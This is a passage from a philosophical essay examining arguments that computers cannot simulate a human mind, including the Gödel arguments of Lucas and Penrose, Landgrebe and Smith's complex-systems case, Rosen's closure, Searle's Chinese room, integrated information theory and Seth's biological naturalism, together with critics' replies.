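1. A machine has a definite number of types of operation and built-in assumptions, so one could write them down as the rules and axioms of a formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a Gödel sentence that it cannot produce as true.
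3. A human being who follows Gödel's proof can see that this sentence is true.
4. So the machine is not an adequate model of the human mind, and the same goes for every other machine.

Lucas compares the dispute to a game. The mechanist, who thinks the mind is a machine, goes first and presents a specific machine. Lucas then finds its Gödel sentence. The mechanist may build a better machine that includes this sentence as an axiom, or one that keeps adding Gödel sentences by rule, but the improved machine has a Gödel sentence of its own. Turing had already pointed out that a person who wins this way beats only one machine at a time, and that some other machine could do as well as the person. Lucas answers that the mechanist needs a single machine that can do everything a mind can, and will never have one.

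The problem is in step 3, because Lucas can see that the machine's Gödel sentence is true only if he can see that the machine is consistent. He gives good reasons for thinking that people are consistent apart from their mistakes. When people notice that two of their statements contradict each other, they withdraw one, whereas an inconsistent system can prove anything. He adds that an informal argument for one's own consistency may be sound even if no one could formalise it. But if a mechanist gave him a program as complicated as a brain, he could not use these arguments to determine whether the program was consistent. The machine itself can already prove that *if* it is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true.

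Koellner gives an example of how much step 3 assumes. Adding the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, to Peano arithmetic as an extra axiom produces a system that is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true. When Koellner wrote, nobody knew whether it was, and the Clay Institute was offering a million dollars for the answer. The same construction works for any P-sentence, so someone who could tell whether any given system is consistent could also tell whether any given Turing machine ever halts. No Turing machine can do that, so crediting people with this ability at the start assumes the conclusion.

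One could suspect that Lucas's argument fails only because he states it loosely. Koellner rules this out for a wide range of assumptions. He uses a formal system called EAT, which has axioms for arithmetic, for truth and for what the ideal mind can prove. The axioms are generous to Lucas. The ideal mind knows every truth of elementary logic, including ones with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Whatever it knows is true, and it knows that it knows it. Gödel's disjunction is a theorem of EAT. William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson worked out how three versions of mechanism fare under the same axioms:

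| Claim | Compatible with EAT? | Proved by |
|---|---|---|
| Some Turing machine proves exactly what the ideal mind can prove | Yes | Reinhardt |
| The ideal mind can know that some such machine exists | Yes | Carlson |
| There is a particular machine that the ideal mind can know to be the right one | No | Reinhardt |

The last two claims are easy to confuse. Someone can know that one of a million lottery tickets will win without knowing which one. Gödel's theorem rules out knowing which machine one is, but Lucas concluded that one is not a machine. His conclusion requires assumptions beyond those of EAT, and Koellner finds none in Lucas's writing or Penrose's early work.

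### Penrose's first argument

Penrose is more careful than Lucas in *Shadows of the Mind*, and first concludes that mathematicians are not using a "knowably sound" algorithm to find out what is true. Chalmers (1995) accepts this in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, and a version of it is provable in EAT. A mechanist can still say that mathematicians use a sound algorithm that they cannot know to be sound, or that they use an unsound one. Penrose argues at length against both possibilities.

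Penrose argues against the possibility that mathematicians use an unknowable algorithm. He says that a formal system consists of axioms and rules, and that mathematicians would not rely on any they found dubious. If each one is visibly correct, he argues, the whole system is visibly sound. Chalmers replies that the algorithm need not be written as axioms and rules. It might be a simulation of an entire brain, which takes in a mathematical statement, runs for a while, and outputs "yes" or "no". One can convert such a program into a system of axioms and rules that accepts the same statements, but the rules might be as complicated as the original program, and nobody could tell by inspection that they were valid. This reply is convincing, and it is especially relevant here because the program in question is a brain simulation.

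Chalmers also considers someone who finds out from brain research which program she runs. She would be using information from outside the program. A machine can, without contradiction, learn from outside that it is consistent, because Gödel's theorem limits only what the machine can prove from its own resources.

Penrose admits that an unknowable sound algorithm is logically possible, but he finds it very far-fetched. It would have to settle questions that the standard axioms of set theory cannot, and such questions had no bearing on our ancestors' survival. He thinks natural selection favoured a general, non-computational capacity for understanding. He also considers robots that learn mathematics through training or artificial evolution. Even if nobody could understand the finished robots, their designers would know the procedures that produced them. He argues that one could use those procedures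 to construct the formal system that captures what the robots can prove.

Neither point settles much. Natural selection could have favoured a general, computational capacity for learning that people later used for set theory. An engineer who knows exactly how a robot was trained may still not know whether everything it later asserts is true.

The other possibility is that mathematicians' reasoning is unsound. Mathematicians do make mistakes, as the computer scientist Drew McDermott argued against Penrose. His examples include a famous false proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map. Penrose replies that such errors can be corrected, and that his argument concerns what mathematicians could establish in principle. He warns that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, science would collapse with it. Chalmers doesn't want to rest his case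 on unsoundness either.

But the appeal to what is possible in principle weakens the argument against simulation. The simulation would be of an actual mathematician's brain, and actual mathematicians make mistakes and die. Penrose considers whether they might be computational even though the ideal they strive for is not, and grants that this may seem "not unreasonable". He then asks how they could approach a non-computable ideal if they were computers. A program can do this by running Turing machines for longer and longer and looking for proofs in stronger and stronger systems. It will settle more and more halting questions, though, like any mathematician, it will never settle them all.

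### Feferman's corrections

The logician Solomon Feferman checked the technical parts of *Shadows of the Mind* and found several errors. Penrose had treated the claim that a system is *omega-consistent* as a P-sentence, which it isn't. Omega-consistency is a stronger property than consistency. A system lacks it if the system proves that some number meets a certain condition but also proves, for each particular number, that it doesn't. Penrose also used "sound" in two senses, sometimes meaning that all the P-sentences a system proves are true and sometimes that all its theorems are true.

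Feferman points out another mistake that shows how easily intuition can fail here. Penrose thought that adding a consistent system's Gödel sentence to it always produces another consistent system. A counterexample is the system F, which consists of Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". F is consistent because Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency and so cannot refute the axiom. The Gödel sentence of F is equivalent to the claim that F is consistent, which implies that Peano arithmetic is consistent too. Adding this sentence to F therefore contradicts the axiom.

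Penrose accepted the corrections and changed the notation in later printings. Feferman agrees that the corrections do not by themselves undermine the conclusion. He finds a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but says Penrose's argument does not strengthen that conviction. He also disputes that mathematicians come to trust a system only by grasping the abstract objects it describes. Logicians can sometimes show that a doubtful system is consistent if a less doubtful one is, and much of everyday mathematics needs only weak systems.

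### The second argument

Most reviewers overlooked another argument in *Shadows of the Mind*, which Chalmers considers much more interesting. It does not require anyone to inspect a program and see that it is sound. In the version that Penrose gives in his reply to critics, a mathematician considers a formal system F and reasons:

1. Suppose that I am F, meaning that F captures all the methods of proof available to me.
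2. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with the added axiom "I am F". I am supposing this axiom to be true, so F′ is sound as well.
4. So the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
5. But I have just worked out that this sentence is true, using my own methods and the supposition that I am F. F′ contains exactly those, so F′ should be able to prove it.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

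F could be any formal system, so none seems to capture the mathematician's methods. Chalmers starts from a stronger supposition, "I *know* that I am F", and so draws a weaker conclusion, that nobody could discover which formal system they were. Penrose insists that "I am F" is enough for the original conclusion.

Chalmers finds no obvious flaw but traces the contradiction to step 2. With help from Daryl McCullough, he shows that a reasoner who is certain of her own consistency runs into trouble whether or not she is a machine. Write B(A) for "I believe A", where belief means complete mathematical certainty. Suppose that she accepts the following:

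- Whenever I can assert A, I can also assert B(A).
- If I believe A, and believe that A implies C, then I believe C.
- If I believe A, then I believe that I believe it.
- I do not believe any contradiction.

She can use diagonalisation to construct a sentence S equivalent to "I do not believe S". She then reasons: "If I believed S, I would believe both that I don't believe S and that I do, which is a contradiction. I never believe a contradiction, so I don't believe S. S is equivalent to that, so S is true." She has now asserted S, and by the first assumption she must also assert that she believes it, although she has just proved that she doesn't.

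This derivation doesn't assume that the reasoner is computable, so Chalmers thinks Penrose was wrong to blame the contradiction on step 1. The first three assumptions look harmless, so the one to give up is the fourth, at least as something the reasoner can be certain of. Perhaps we are sound but cannot know it beyond all doubt.

Penrose replies that a reasoner can believe in her own soundness if she is careful about what she asserts. Suppose she asserts all the true P-sentences and nothing else. She can also privately believe that all her assertions are true without contradiction, because S is not a P-sentence and so she never asserts it. Penrose says the steps of his own argument need soundness only for P-sentences, so they escape the objection. He adds that the whole point of a proof is to produce belief, so it would be odd for mathematicians not to trust their methods.

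The reply shows that self-trust need not be contradictory, but this doesn't rescue the argument. The imaginary reasoner answers halting questions that no Turing machine can answer, so she is by definition not a machine, and her consistency is not evidence about people. The contradiction in step 6 could still mean either that the mathematician is not F or that he cannot be as certain as step 2 requires that all his methods are sound, including the ones he uses to reason about himself. A mechanist will choose the second explanation. Mathematicians do trust their methods, but they can do so without proof that the methods never fail.

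Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, tests the argument formally. The argument needs a notion of truth that applies even to sentences that themselves contain the word "true", and a similar notion of provability. Without careful rules, such notions can lead to the paradox of "this sentence is false". In DTK, a formal system with such rules, Gödel's disjunction is provable, but neither of its alternatives can be proved or refuted. Penrose's argument is invalid in this system. Koellner finds that the result holds under stronger assumptions about provability, and gives reasons to doubt that any plausible change to the theory of truth would alter it.

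Gödel hoped that solving these paradoxes would produce a clear proof that the mind is not a machine, but Koellner's results suggest that it will not. They don't show that the mind is a machine, and a defender of Penrose could still propose different rules. But at present the Gödel argument is not a good reason to deny that a computer could simulate a mathematician.

### From understanding to physics

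Suppose nevertheless that human understanding is not computable. Penrose accepts premise 1, so he thinks understanding depends on the physical laws at work in the brain. If a computer could calculate the effects of all those laws, it could simulate a mathematician's brain and reproduce her judgements. We have supposed that no computer can do this, so at least one of those laws must be non-computable.

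This inference is sound if premise 1 is true. Penrose then looks for the noncomputable law. He expects Newton's mechanics to be computable, and doubts that the curious cases others have found in electromagnetism matter physically. Chaos, in which tiny differences at the start grow into enormous ones, makes prediction hard in practice, but it only adds something like randomness, which a brain could not use to recognise mathematical truths. He therefore turns to collapse, where he thinks quantum theory is incomplete for reasons unrelated to minds.

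Penrose brings in gravity to explain how a quantum superposition ends. A superposition is a state that combines two alternatives, such as an object being here and being there. According to general relativity, mass bends space-time, so if a massive enough object is in a superposition of two places, two differently shaped space-times are in superposition as well. Penrose proposes that this combined state is unstable and ends by itself in one alternative or the other. He claims that Einstein's account of gravity must change the rules of quantum theory, not that gravitational forces matter in neurons. He and Stuart Hameroff have suggested that the process takes place in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells.

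Gravity could cause collapse without making it non-computable. The physicist Lajos Diósi made a similar proposal in 1989, and Penrose describes a later, corrected version of it as extremely close to his own. In that version the outcomes are purely random, so a computer could simulate them with random draws. Penrose adds the claim that the selection among the superposed states is non-computable, but concedes that his physical reasons for expecting this are "far from conclusive". Almost all the support for non-computable collapse therefore comes from the Gödel argument.

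Penrose also points out that the Gödel argument applies to oracle machines, which are Turing machines with an extra command that correctly answers any question about whether an ordinary Turing machine halts. The missing physics would therefore have to go beyond oracle machines, then beyond machines that answer halting questions about oracle machines, and so on through a very long series. He takes this as a sign of how mysterious understanding is. It could equally be a sign that the argument proves too much, since it would exclude one precisely defined candidate after another for reasons unconnected with how neurons work.

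The philosopher Tim Maudlin questioned whether non-computable physics would ever show in behaviour. He argued, as Aaronson did with his finite list of replies, that some program could produce everything a person says and does in a lifetime. Penrose answers that astronomers also have only finitely many observations of the planets, and that by Maudlin's reasoning no observations could ever support one theory over another. A stored table of answers would have to be exponentially larger than the person it imitated, and whoever filled it in would need to understand the questions.

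This is a fair answer to Maudlin. Physicists could have evidence for a non-computable law the same way they have evidence for deterministic ones, by testing a theory's other predictions and then working out mathematically what the theory implies. But they would need a theory to test, and Penrose did not have one.

### What AI mathematics adds

Penrose also predicted limits on what computers would be able to do. *Shadows of the Mind* contains an imaginary dialogue with a robot mathematician, and in 1996 Penrose wrote that he certainly did not believe a computer-controlled robot could talk so fluently and intelligently. He expected sensitive enough questioning to eventually expose most computers. Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, writes that AI systems now outperform most people at most intellectual tasks that are well-defined enough to judge, and can discuss Gödel's theorem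 better than most people can. Nobody had to build in a special capacity for self-reference, because it came from the same general training that taught the systems to discuss other subjects. This also weakens Penrose's argument from natural selection by showing that a computational process can acquire abstract abilities that nobody specifically selected for. Aaronson leaves open whether consciousness involves exotic physics.

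The new theorems that AI systems proved in 2026 do not formally refute the Gödel argument. A machine can list every theorem of a formal system by generating all possible proofs in turn, so the argument never implied that any of those theorems was beyond a machine. But Feferman thought it ridiculous to suppose that mathematicians search this way. He wrote that they find proofs through heuristic reasoning, insight and inspiration, and he agreed with Penrose that machines cannot share the understanding involved. Listing every possible proof would take far too long to reach a deep one, so AI systems must search much more selectively. They do this on ordinary computers, which is strong evidence against the claim that finding deep proofs takes non-computable insight. Penrose could argue that the systems' understanding comes from the human mathematics they learned from, but this is harder to maintain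 when no human had managed to prove the theorem.

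## The case that the brain cannot be modelled even if its physics is known

Penrose calls for new physics because he thinks no computable law could produce human understanding. Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith are just as pessimistic about computers but don't call for new physics. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (second edition, 2025), they argue that it is mathematically impossible to build artificial intelligence equal to human intelligence. They are strict materialists, but they object to premise 4, that an adequate model of a brain could exist.

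*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) responds to the simulation argument. It argues that computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models, so if people cannot construct an adequate model of a brain, no amount of computing power will reproduce what the brain does.

### Logic systems and complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith call something a *logic system* if explicit equations capture its behaviour, as they do for most engineered devices. A system needs more than many parts to be a *complex system* in their sense. *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* (Simon, 2023) lists the seven properties that the first edition of their book attributes to complex systems. The table adds an example of each from the brain.

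| Property | Meaning | In a brain |
|---|---|---|
| Change and evolution | Parts, and kinds of part, come and go | Neurons grow and lose connections |
| Element-dependent interactions | Different parts interact in different ways | An enzyme acts on some molecules and not on others |
| Force overlay | All four basic forces act together | Gravity, electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces act on its atoms |
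| Non-ergodicity | Averages over many cases do not predict a single history | An injury can change one person's behaviour for good |
| Drivenness | A supply of energy keeps the system away from equilibrium | Blood brings glucose and oxygen |
| Context-dependence | The boundary with the surroundings keeps shifting | Hormones pass in from the blood |
| Chaos | Small differences at the start can grow into large ones | Researchers dispute how much chaos a healthy brain has |

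Landgrebe and Smith call a model *synoptic* if engineers could use it to build the system or imitate its behaviour, and *adequate* if its errors are too small to matter for the purpose in hand. They claim that nobody can produce a model that is both for a complex system, even for the simplest living thing. Fjelland (2024), in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, endorses the argument and repeats their example of an archaeon, a single-celled organism that resembles a bacterium. More than 100,000 biomolecules interact inside it, and nobody can write down a mathematical model of the whole. On this view, Chalmers goes wrong at his first step, when he calls the brain a machine.

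Whether a brain has some of these properties depends on how one describes it. A model that lists proteins and connections goes out of date when a neuron makes a new protein or grows a new connection, but a model that lists electrons, nuclei and fields does not, because the new protein is only a new arrangement of them. Force overlay also depends on the level of description. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), the computer scientist William Rapaport quotes the book's remark that "we have no idea how this happens". That may be fair about whole cells, but it is wrong about the basic physics, since the Core Theory covers all four forces together under the conditions inside a skull.

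### Ergodicity and a losing gamble

Landgrebe and Smith rest the formal part of their case on non-ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all possible cases at once. For a quantity X(t) that changes over time, this means

lim (T→∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X].

The left side is the average over time in a single history, and the right side is the average over all possible histories. Their example is a bottle of water at rest in perfect equilibrium. In the long run, a single molecule spends equal time in equal-sized parts of the bottle, so its history shows how all the molecules are distributed. This stops being true if someone heats or shakes the bottle.

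They take an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. Suppose a player starts with £100 and tosses a fair coin in each round. Heads multiplies her money by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average growth factor is

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05,

which suggests a gain of 5% a round. But someone who keeps playing gets about as many tails as heads, and one of each multiplies her money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Her typical growth factor per round is √0.9 ≈ 0.949, a loss of about 5%.

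After 100 rounds the average wealth is about £13,150, but a player with 50 heads and 50 tails has 52 pence. Only about one player in seven ends with more than they started with, and a few extremely lucky players account for most of the average. As *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) explains, one average takes the number of players to infinity, and the other takes the length of play to infinity. If changing the order of these two limits changes the answer, the system is not ergodic.

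This matters for machine learning. A program that learns from n examples, each with an input xᵢ and a correct output yᵢ, adjusts its function f to make the average error on those examples small:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ measures the error on a single example. A low value is a guide to new cases only if they come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so no sample of past behaviour is an adequate guide to what comes next. They also expect machines to fail at anything absent from their training material. That is hard to reconcile with the new theorems AI systems proved in 2026.

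Their concern is still reasonable for a program trained to imitate a woman from recordings of what she has said. If she falls ill or changes her religion, the recordings will be a poor guide. But a simulation built from the structure of her brain starts from the state of her neurons and calculates what they do next, rather than learning from samples of her behaviour. If an illness alters her neurons, a good simulation that includes the illness will alter the simulated neurons too.

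Someone who had watched only a few people play the gamble might badly misjudge it, but someone who knew the rule could write a short program that tossed a simulated coin and multiplied the player's money by 1.5 or 0.6. The simulated winnings would have the right distribution, and the process would be just as non-ergodic on the computer. Landgrebe and Smith warn that this simple example does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack its regularity. They may be right, but then the programmer's problem would be not knowing the rule, and non-ergodicity gives no reason to think there isn't one.

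The book also argues, more abstractly, that a program can only model a logic system, because any program is a process in a computer and a computer is a logic system. The philosopher Jonathan Simon replies in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024) that this confuses the computer with what its program describes. He mentions Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to a simple rule, but one has to run the program to see what it will do. If an "adequate" model must give the answer without running the full simulation, complex systems may have no adequate model, but such a system could still be a program.

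### Three replies to the argument from physics

Landgrebe and Smith consider the objection that the brain is a finite physical system and that, by a principle due to David Deutsch, a universal quantum computer can simulate any such system.

They reply, correctly, that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture about physics and not a theorem. They also claim that modern physics provides only very incomplete models of nature, which, with small exceptions, suit artificial or highly idealised settings. This objection is close to Cartwright's doubt about premise 2, and the same answer applies.

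Applying the Schrödinger equation to a brain would require the energy term, H, and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. The model would also have to include the surroundings, with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Landgrebe and Smith reply that nobody has such a model or could measure the starting state.

The Hamiltonian, H, is less of an obstacle than this argument implies. For ordinary matter, it is mostly a sum of standard terms for the motion of electrons and nuclei and the electrical forces between them. The sum for a brain is enormously long, but it requires no new kind of term. The brain's surroundings are also less of a problem, because behaving the same means having the same probability of each response to the same inputs. The simulation needs signals, hormones and oxygen like those the brain receives, but it does not need to predict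 which inputs will arrive.

One obstacle to simulating a particular brain is measuring its starting state. According to quantum theory, nobody can measure the complete state of a single object, because measuring some of its properties disturbs others. Nobody will ever have an exact quantum description of a particular living brain, though a simulation may not need that much precision.

But a model can exist even if nobody can obtain it, just as a beach has a definite number of grains of sand at noon today that nobody will ever know. Premise 4 claims only that the model exists. If known and computable laws govern the brain, the equations exist, and a physical brain has some physical state at every moment. It remains open whether a finite description of that state is enough. Landgrebe and Smith do not dispute that the equations exist: "We do not claim that a complex system's dynamics are uncomputable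 once known." They also accept that their position is compatible with simulability in principle. So they are rejecting a stronger claim than premise 4, that people could obtain the model.

Rapaport finds the same gap in the book. He distinguishes two meanings of "cannot": that mathematicians know of no method for modelling complex systems, and that no such method could exist. The book asserts the second and compares it to the halting problem, but that comparison requires a proof, and Rapaport finds none. He finds only evidence for the first, the opinions of Feynman and Heisenberg, and the claim that success would take a greater advance than the invention of calculus. He answers that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either. Without a proof, Landgrebe and Smith are entitled to claim only that nobody currently knows how to model a brain.

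Finally, Landgrebe and Smith reply that even an exact simulation of a brain would follow only one path of a non-ergodic system, and so would not predict an open environment. But a brain also follows only one path, and a simulation with the right probabilities behaves the same way even if it follows a different path. Landgrebe and Smith say that people respond well to new situations without preparation. If so, such a simulation would too, whether or not anyone could have forecast the situation. *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* adds that people don't forecast such things very well themselves, so they pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella.

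### The practical objection

Much of this argument still holds as a warning to anyone who wants to build the simulation. Physicists know the equations for particles, but a simulation that starts from particles needs a description of about 10²⁶ of them and a computer that can handle it. Starting from neurons leaves far fewer quantities to measure, but nobody knows the equations. The builders would have to find out how each type of neuron responds, how its connections strengthen, which proteins it makes and how all this changes over months. A model that fits a neuron today may fail next month because the neuron has changed in a way the model has no variable for. The properties in the table describe this problem well.

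The book claims that any approximation would fail because its errors would grow exponentially, but it doesn't show this. Whether such errors matter depends on how exact a simulation has to be. Simon points out that NASA reached and deflected an asteroid, even though the equations for several bodies under gravity generally have no exact solution that anyone can write down. But nobody can predict whether it will rain on a given street a month from now, and it isn't yet clear which case a brain resembles more.

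Builders also might not have to copy anyone in particular. Simon compares forecasting where one hurricane will make landfall with building a model that produces realistic hurricanes. The second is much easier, and he thinks it is enough for human-level intelligence. Builders would not have to scan a living person, since they could start from any state that a human brain might be in. But to find out what a particular woman would say, they would need to copy her brain, and Simon grants that even then nobody may be able to predict every hard choice she makes. A simulation can behave as she does without predicting each choice, because it only has to get the odds right, but that still requires a great deal of information about her.

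### Rosen's closed loops

Some biologists argue instead that living things are organised in a way that no computer can reproduce, so even complete measurements would not help. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen gave the best-known version of this argument in *Life Itself* (1991).

Rosen started from the fact that organisms make their own working parts. Enzymes turn food into the materials of a cell, but enzymes wear out, so the cell must make new ones, and it must also make whatever makes them. To avoid an endless series of makers, Rosen closed the loop. Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, write his scheme as three equations:

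f(A) = B, Φ(B) = f, B(f) = Φ.

Here A is the food and f is the metabolism that turns it into B, the cell's network of products. Φ repairs the metabolism by making f out of B, and B makes Φ out of f. Rosen called this "closure to efficient causation". An efficient cause, in Aristotle's sense, is whatever does the making, and this system produces all of its own efficient causes. He argued that no Turing machine could simulate such a loop, because a program would have to split each element into a separate part for each of its roles, and each split would require another, without end.

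Mossio and colleagues show that the loop is computable after all. Substituting the first and third equations into the second gives

f = ((f(A))(f))(f(A)).

If G(f) is the right-hand side, the problem is to find an f for which f = G(f). The proposed solution uses the lambda calculus, a notation for functions that can compute exactly what Turing machines can and that lets a function take itself as input. It has an operator Y such that Y(G) = G(Y(G)) for any G, so f = Y(G) is a solution. In practice this would be three programs, each of which writes the next.

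*Closing the Loop* (2024) defends Rosen and says that many critics misunderstand him. It quotes his definition of simulation, which requires a Turing machine to halt after a finite number of steps with the answer on its tape. Programs that loop may never halt, but a brain simulation doesn't need to, as long as it computes the brain's state at any given later time in a finite number of steps.

Rosen also distinguished a simulation from a model, which in his sense must have the same pattern of causes as the original. A computer's operation does not produce its own hardware, so Mossio and colleagues agree that a computer cannot model life in this strict sense. This is a reason to deny that a simulated cell is alive, but not to doubt that it behaves correctly. Their result refutes only Rosen's argument from closure. They agree with him that not every natural process is computable, and allow that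 richer definitions of life might pose problems for computation.

Another difficulty is Rosen's definition of complexity, which counts a system as complex if at least one of its models is not simulable. *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) objects that systems do not "have" models, because people assign models to them for their own purposes. Even on Rosen's definition, a complex system could have another model that a computer can run and that gives the right behaviour. Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, adds that Rosen's argument treats living systems as unchanging over time and independent of their material. These are strange assumptions about organisms, which change constantly.

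### The problem of relevance

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, build on Rosen but argue mainly from a different problem. A bacterium that meets sugar and a toxin in the same place must somehow pick out what matters before it can respond sensibly, and no one could list in advance everything that might matter to an organism. But an algorithm works with objects and operations that a programmer has specified. A second algorithm to decide what is relevant wouldn't help, because it would need a specification too. They conclude that no algorithmic model can fully capture how organisms behave and evolve.

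They concede that computers can approximate aspects of what organisms do, and that their own account of how an organism sustains itself is "completely compatible with the known laws of physics".

These concessions make the position hard to maintain against a simulation built from physics. To simulate the bacterium, a programmer would need to list its atoms and the laws they follow, but not what matters to it. If sugar matters to the bacterium, that will show in how the atoms of its receptors and flagella move. The program's fixed list of possibilities consists of arrangements of atoms, which already include everything the bacterium could do. To show that the simulation would go wrong, Jaeger and colleagues would need to identify a process in the bacterium that departs from the known laws or makes them non-computable. They offer Rosen's closure as a counterexample to the physical Church–Turing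 thesis, but Mossio and colleagues have shown how to compute it.

The concession about approximation also weakens Jaeger and colleagues' argument more than it may seem to, because a process is computable if it can be approximated to any chosen precision. If they think simulations of a bacterium must stop short of some level of precision, they need to say what in the bacterium sets the limit. Their argument may still be right about biological explanation. Perhaps no finite list of goals, functions and opportunities will cover everything that evolution produces, even if a computer could follow every atom involved.

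## The case that a simulation could act like a person without having a mind

John Searle, who holds position B, accepts that a simulation of the woman with the burned hand could give the same answers as the real woman, but denies that the simulation would be in pain. Anyone who agrees with him has to explain why the real woman's words are evidence of pain when the same words from the simulation are not.

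### Searle's water pipes

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagined himself in a room with an English rule book that told him which Chinese characters to send out in reply to the ones that came in. He recognised the characters only by their shapes. His answers were as good as a native speaker's, but he understood none of them, and he concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

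Some of Searle's opponents objected that such a program is nothing like a brain, and proposed one that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's head. Searle replied with another story, in which a man operates a huge system of water pipes and each connection stands for a synapse, the junction between two neurons. When a question arrives, the man looks up which valves to open and shut, and the answer comes out of the pipes. The man still knows no Chinese, and Searle thought it absurd to say that the pipes did. In his view, the pipes reproduce the pattern of the neurons' firing but not the brain's power to produce understanding.

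A common response is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the instructions and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This answer isn't decisive, because we would expect him not to understand even if his calculations did produce a second mind. He would know the numbers that described its neurons but not what it was thinking. Searle fairly complained that his critics assume the second mind without argument, but his story doesn't rule it out.

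Searle compares a simulated brain with a simulated storm, which leaves nobody wet. The comparison shows that a simulation doesn't always have the properties of the thing it simulates. But a simulated pocket calculator that adds two and three really adds them. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* states the general rule that a simulation is guaranteed to produce the real thing only if the thing is itself a computation. Searle's opponents think that a mind is a computation, as addition is, so the storm comparison is no reason for them to change their view.

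Searle allowed that a machine could think if it had "causal powers equal to those of the brain", but he did not say which powers. His 1980 argument was about understanding, and he later extended its conclusion to consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that the argument doesn't directly support this extension.

### Integrated information theory

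The neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch are more specific about the powers a conscious system needs. They defend integrated information theory (IIT), which starts from features that every experience is supposed to have, such as being unified, and works out what a physical system would need in order to have them. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, conclude that a conscious system needs causal power over itself, meaning that its present state must make some of its own past and future states more likely than others.

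Some electronic gates switch on when exactly one of their two inputs was on a moment earlier. If such a gate is on now, its inputs must have been in one of only two of their four possible states. To measure how unified a system is, the theorist works out all its causal power of this type, then calculates how much that would change if the system were cut in two where the cut makes the least difference. The result is a number called Φ (phi). If Φ is zero, the parts account for everything the whole can do. According to the theory, where systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious, and its Φ is the amount of consciousness it has.

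The theory explains some puzzling facts about brains. The cerebellum contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, but patients who lose nearly all of it walk unsteadily and slur their speech without reporting any loss of consciousness. According to IIT, this is because the cerebellum consists of small modules that work largely independently, which gives it a low Φ. Experimenters have also sent magnetic pulses into people's brains and recorded the electrical response, which is widespread and varied in conscious people but either stays local or becomes much the same everywhere in deep sleep and under general anaesthesia.

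Tononi and Koch apply the theory to a computer that simulates a human brain down to its synapses. They point out that a simulated star does not bend space-time around the computer, and that a simulated brain likewise has only a simulated Φ. But the computer is a physical object, so they also consider the Φ of its parts. Each transistor exchanges signals with only a few others, so they suspect that the machine would count as many tiny systems, each with a very low Φ. It would then experience "next to nothing", however accurate the simulation was.

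If they are right, whether a computer is conscious hardly depends on the program it runs. A computer with very different wiring might have a high Φ whether it ran the same simulation or calculated a company's payroll. IIT also attributes a trace of experience to a light sensor connected to a single bit of memory. Tononi and Koch compare this with matter one degree above absolute zero, which still contains a little heat although it is, for practical purposes, as cold as matter gets.

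They also describe a machine that would behave like a person but have a Φ of exactly zero. In a brain, signals travel in loops, so a neuron can affect its own later activity. An engineer could replace the loops with a long series of copies of the network, one for each moment, with every signal going forward to the next copy. For a limited number of steps, the series would give the same outputs as the original network. No part of it would affect itself, so according to IIT it would feel nothing.

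The claim about computers is less secure than the rest of the theory. Nobody can calculate Φ exactly for a realistic system, so the low value is an informed guess. The medical evidence doesn't help much. When someone falls into a deep sleep, the regions of the cortex affect each other less, but the computation they carry out together also changes, so people who think consciousness depends on computation would expect consciousness to fade too. To separate the two ideas, experimenters would need two systems with the same computation and different wiring, such as a brain and its simulation, but both would give the same reports, so the reports couldn't show which idea is right.

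### Seth's biological naturalism

Seth thinks a computer may be unable to have a mind because it isn't alive. His view, biological naturalism, is that only living things can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* starts from perception, in which the brain guesses what is causing sensory signals and corrects its guesses when the signals don't fit. The brain makes similar guesses about the inside of the body, mainly to regulate it and keep it alive. Seth connects these guesses with emotions and moods, which feel good or bad because they are part of this regulation. Individual cells also regulate themselves, and each neuron continually rebuilds its own material. A computer doesn't make its own parts, so Seth doubts that it could have the kind of experiences that depend on staying alive.

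Seth's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (January 2026) added an argument about time. An algorithm is the same whether a microsecond or a million years passes between its steps. But a neuron has to resist decay continuously, and experience also seems to flow without gaps. A simulation of the woman could take a century to calculate one second of her life and still produce the right words in the right order. If she was in pain during that second, many people will find it hard to believe that the computer would be in pain too, whether for a century or for a second.

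Seth acknowledges that he has no knock-down argument that life is necessary for consciousness, and that his is a minority view. He thinks the idea is worth taking seriously partly because everything that most people agree is conscious is also alive. But all of those things also have nervous systems that process information, so the observation doesn't favour life over computation.

One could reply to Seth that simulated rain would feel wet to a simulated person standing in it. Seth answers that this assumes the simulated person feels something, which is the point in question.

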